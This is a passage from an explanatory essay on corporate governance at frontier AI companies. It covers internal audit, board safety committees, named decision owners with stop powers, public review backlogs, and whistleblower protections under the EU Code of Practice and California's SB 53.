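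| A risk committee of managers | G42 90%, median 0% |
| Rules for go or no-go decisions | Ten companies at 50% or more |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%, eight companies at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%, seven companies at 0% |
| Oversight by a board committee | OpenAI and Naver 90%, nine companies at 10% or less |

Most companies therefore describe when a model may go ahead, but few make clear who owns the risk if it does. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. A framework that combined the best governance provisions from all twelve companies would score 75%, so companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. Risk analysis is harder, and combining the best provisions in that area would score only 39%.

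These grades are for written policies, which a company can ignore. xAI scored 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, partly because it promised to protect whistleblowers. xAI published the graded version in August 2025, and Devin Kim alleges that the company fired him the next month after he complained about Grok's safety. The grades can also understate what a company does. Google's model cards describe evaluations by people outside the development team, but the researchers didn't count model cards, so this practice could not raise Google's score. They also graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance.

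Readers can also learn little from OpenAI's high mark for board oversight alone, because the board's committee can use its powers only if someone tells it about a problem.

### Auditors who report to the board

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) considers internal audit an obvious first step and bases his argument on the Three Lines Model, formerly called the three lines of defense. Most listed companies use the model, especially in finance. The people who make and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Risk specialists help them but also monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups do their jobs properly, and they report to the board instead of to senior management. The European Code divides the work in much the same way.

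If Marc manages the risks of the Thursday launch and Ines tests the model, an auditor would check whether Ines had enough time, whether the summary Dana read included the four trials, and what happened after Ines's last objection. The auditor would not give a third opinion on whether the model is safe.

An auditor comparing lists could have found both OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy in 2025 and its unmonitored cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, without being an expert on how models go wrong. Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact for whistleblowers. That would have given the two employees who complained about monitoring someone else to tell after the executives turned them down.

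He acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the results depend on the auditors' ability to recognize bad practices. At a frontier company, some of the friction would fall on the few people who understand the whole model, whom Lambert already considers a bottleneck. Capture is a serious danger if executives influence the auditors' budget or their next job, as NASA's experience with its safety offices showed. The auditors' limited ability may be the hardest problem to overcome, because training methods change within months and few people know both auditing and frontier models.

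Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results. But well-run companies probably also hire better auditors, so the audits may not have caused those results. The findings also may not apply to AI, because auditors have a clearer idea of what fraud looks like than of what a dangerous training run looks like. Auditors also work on their own schedule. They might have discovered that an xAI employee could bypass the review of Grok's prompt, but they would not have been there to stop the employee who did so at 3:15 a.m.

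### A safety committee required by law

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) proposes that state corporate law require AI startups to have a board safety committee of three independent directors, all experts on AI safety. The committee would recommend rules for the company, require regular audits and set up a structure to hold management to the rules. It is modeled on the committees that American securities rules expect of listed companies, including the audit committee. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost startups money but consider the risk serious enough to justify it.

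The article also includes the best-known example of how weak a board can be. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, nearly 670 of roughly 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Two days later he was reinstated, with a new board. The directors had formal authority over the company's most important appointment but could not make their decision last.

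A required committee would be harder to abolish than a voluntary one, and a chief executive who removed its members would have to replace them with three other independent experts. But the law can't make employees or investors support the committee. It would also depend on management for information, unless auditors or outside evaluators supplied their own evidence. OpenAI already has a committee with considerable powers, so the proposal would change more at xAI. The proposal applies to startups, so it might not cover Google or Meta.

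Directors who are both expert and independent may also be hard to find. Fan and Nguyen call the world of venture capital tight-knit, and the same is true of AI safety. They also describe the committee as serving the shareholders. If its members conclude that a launch would be profitable for shareholders but too dangerous for everyone else, blocking it would conflict with that purpose. The bank studies give some support for having a risk officer report directly to the board, but less for independent directors as such.

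### A name, a power to stop and two clocks

The October proposal in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) has three parts and is meant to be something a company could start on its own within a week.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company name an owner for every important decision. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether the company could still reverse it. The public would see a summary, including whether the owner overrode a warning, but the challengers' names would stay confidential. The record would cover launches and also decisions such as which incidents to class as minor. OpenAI's on-call staff made such a decision on 27 June 2026, when they advised that the cybersecurity test could continue.

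An independent supervisor inside the company would have the power to stop a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model or letting agents work outside a sealed environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and all participating companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors' salaries. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have access but cannot stop these actions. Giving supervisors this power requires a contract and, in the long run, a law. Until then, a company could at least publish who holds each power and who can overrule the holder.

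Under the third part, the company would publish how long it took to build each new model and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had set beforehand. The company would also announce which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

Build time and review time can be misleading on their own. Suppose a company spends five months building each model but works on several at once and finishes one every four weeks. One team reviews them in turn and needs six weeks for each. When the seventh model is ready, 24 weeks after the first, the team has finished only four reviews and two older models are still waiting, even though a review takes much less time than a build. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt" and agree that it matters more than the comparison of the two times. A company should therefore also publish the interval between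 its models, or simply the number of unfinished reviews.

An acceptable answer from a company would have to include a name, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone had used or tested or an admission that nobody had. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts partly meets this standard because it includes a number, but it assigns the pause to teams rather than a named person. Anthropic could supply the name of its Responsible Scaling Officer and the date of the appointment. It would also have to publish how often the officer has refused approval, or say that this has never happened.

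The strongest objection is that, as Thompson warned, the person named may have had little to do with the decision. If Dana signs for the Thursday launch after reading a summary that omits the four trials, the record has her name and not that of the engineer who left them out. A company could also make Ines the owner, give her only two days for her tests and blame her afterwards. Even without bad intentions, people who fear blame may choose what is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who protects his record by refusing the sickest patients.

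Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a review should judge how the person decided, not how things turned out. Someone who disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing would have a good defense. They admit that this only reduces the problem. The European Code adds protection by making executives who run research or products responsible for the risks. Under that rule, Marc or his superior, who both gain from the launch, would own it, and it would be harder to make Ines the scapegoat.

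Companies could also manipulate the numbers, for example by starting the building clock late, and could weaken the supervisor by controlling who gets the job. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. The authors don't claim to have shown that the measures work. But the part they want now would require few resources, and it would have shown who approved the restart of the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, which OpenAI has left open.

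### Who protects the person who objects

Assigning safety decisions to a named person does little good if staff are afraid to tell that person about problems. The Code of Practice lists several signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who share information about systemic risks with the authorities. These are examples, so they bind a company less firmly than a direct prohibition would. The experts who led the drafting saw gaps in Europe's legal protection of whistleblowers. In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for anonymous reports. The office did so in November 2025.

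California's SB 53 is more specific. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to whoever made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. If the warning about OpenAI's monitoring had gone through such a channel, the directors should have heard about it within three months. But the law would not have required anyone to act on the warning, and it may not protect an engineer outside the safety staff.

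OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. That reason is legitimate in principle. Safety staff see unreleased models, security flaws and test results that could help an attacker, and a company that never punished leaks could not protect this information.

A warning usually contains sensitive information too. An employee who wants to show a regulator that a model is dangerous needs the test results, but giving the same results to a competitor could be a leak. Under the Californian law, protection depends mainly on who receives the information. A report to the attorney general can qualify, while the same report to a journalist or a friend at another laboratory generally doesn't. Whether the law would protect the three researchers therefore depends on what they shared and with whom, and the reason OpenAI gave doesn't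 settle that.

An internal auditor or a committee of independent directors could examine such a dismissal confidentially and tell the remaining staff whether it came after a warning. Neither the European Code nor the California law requires companies to arrange this.
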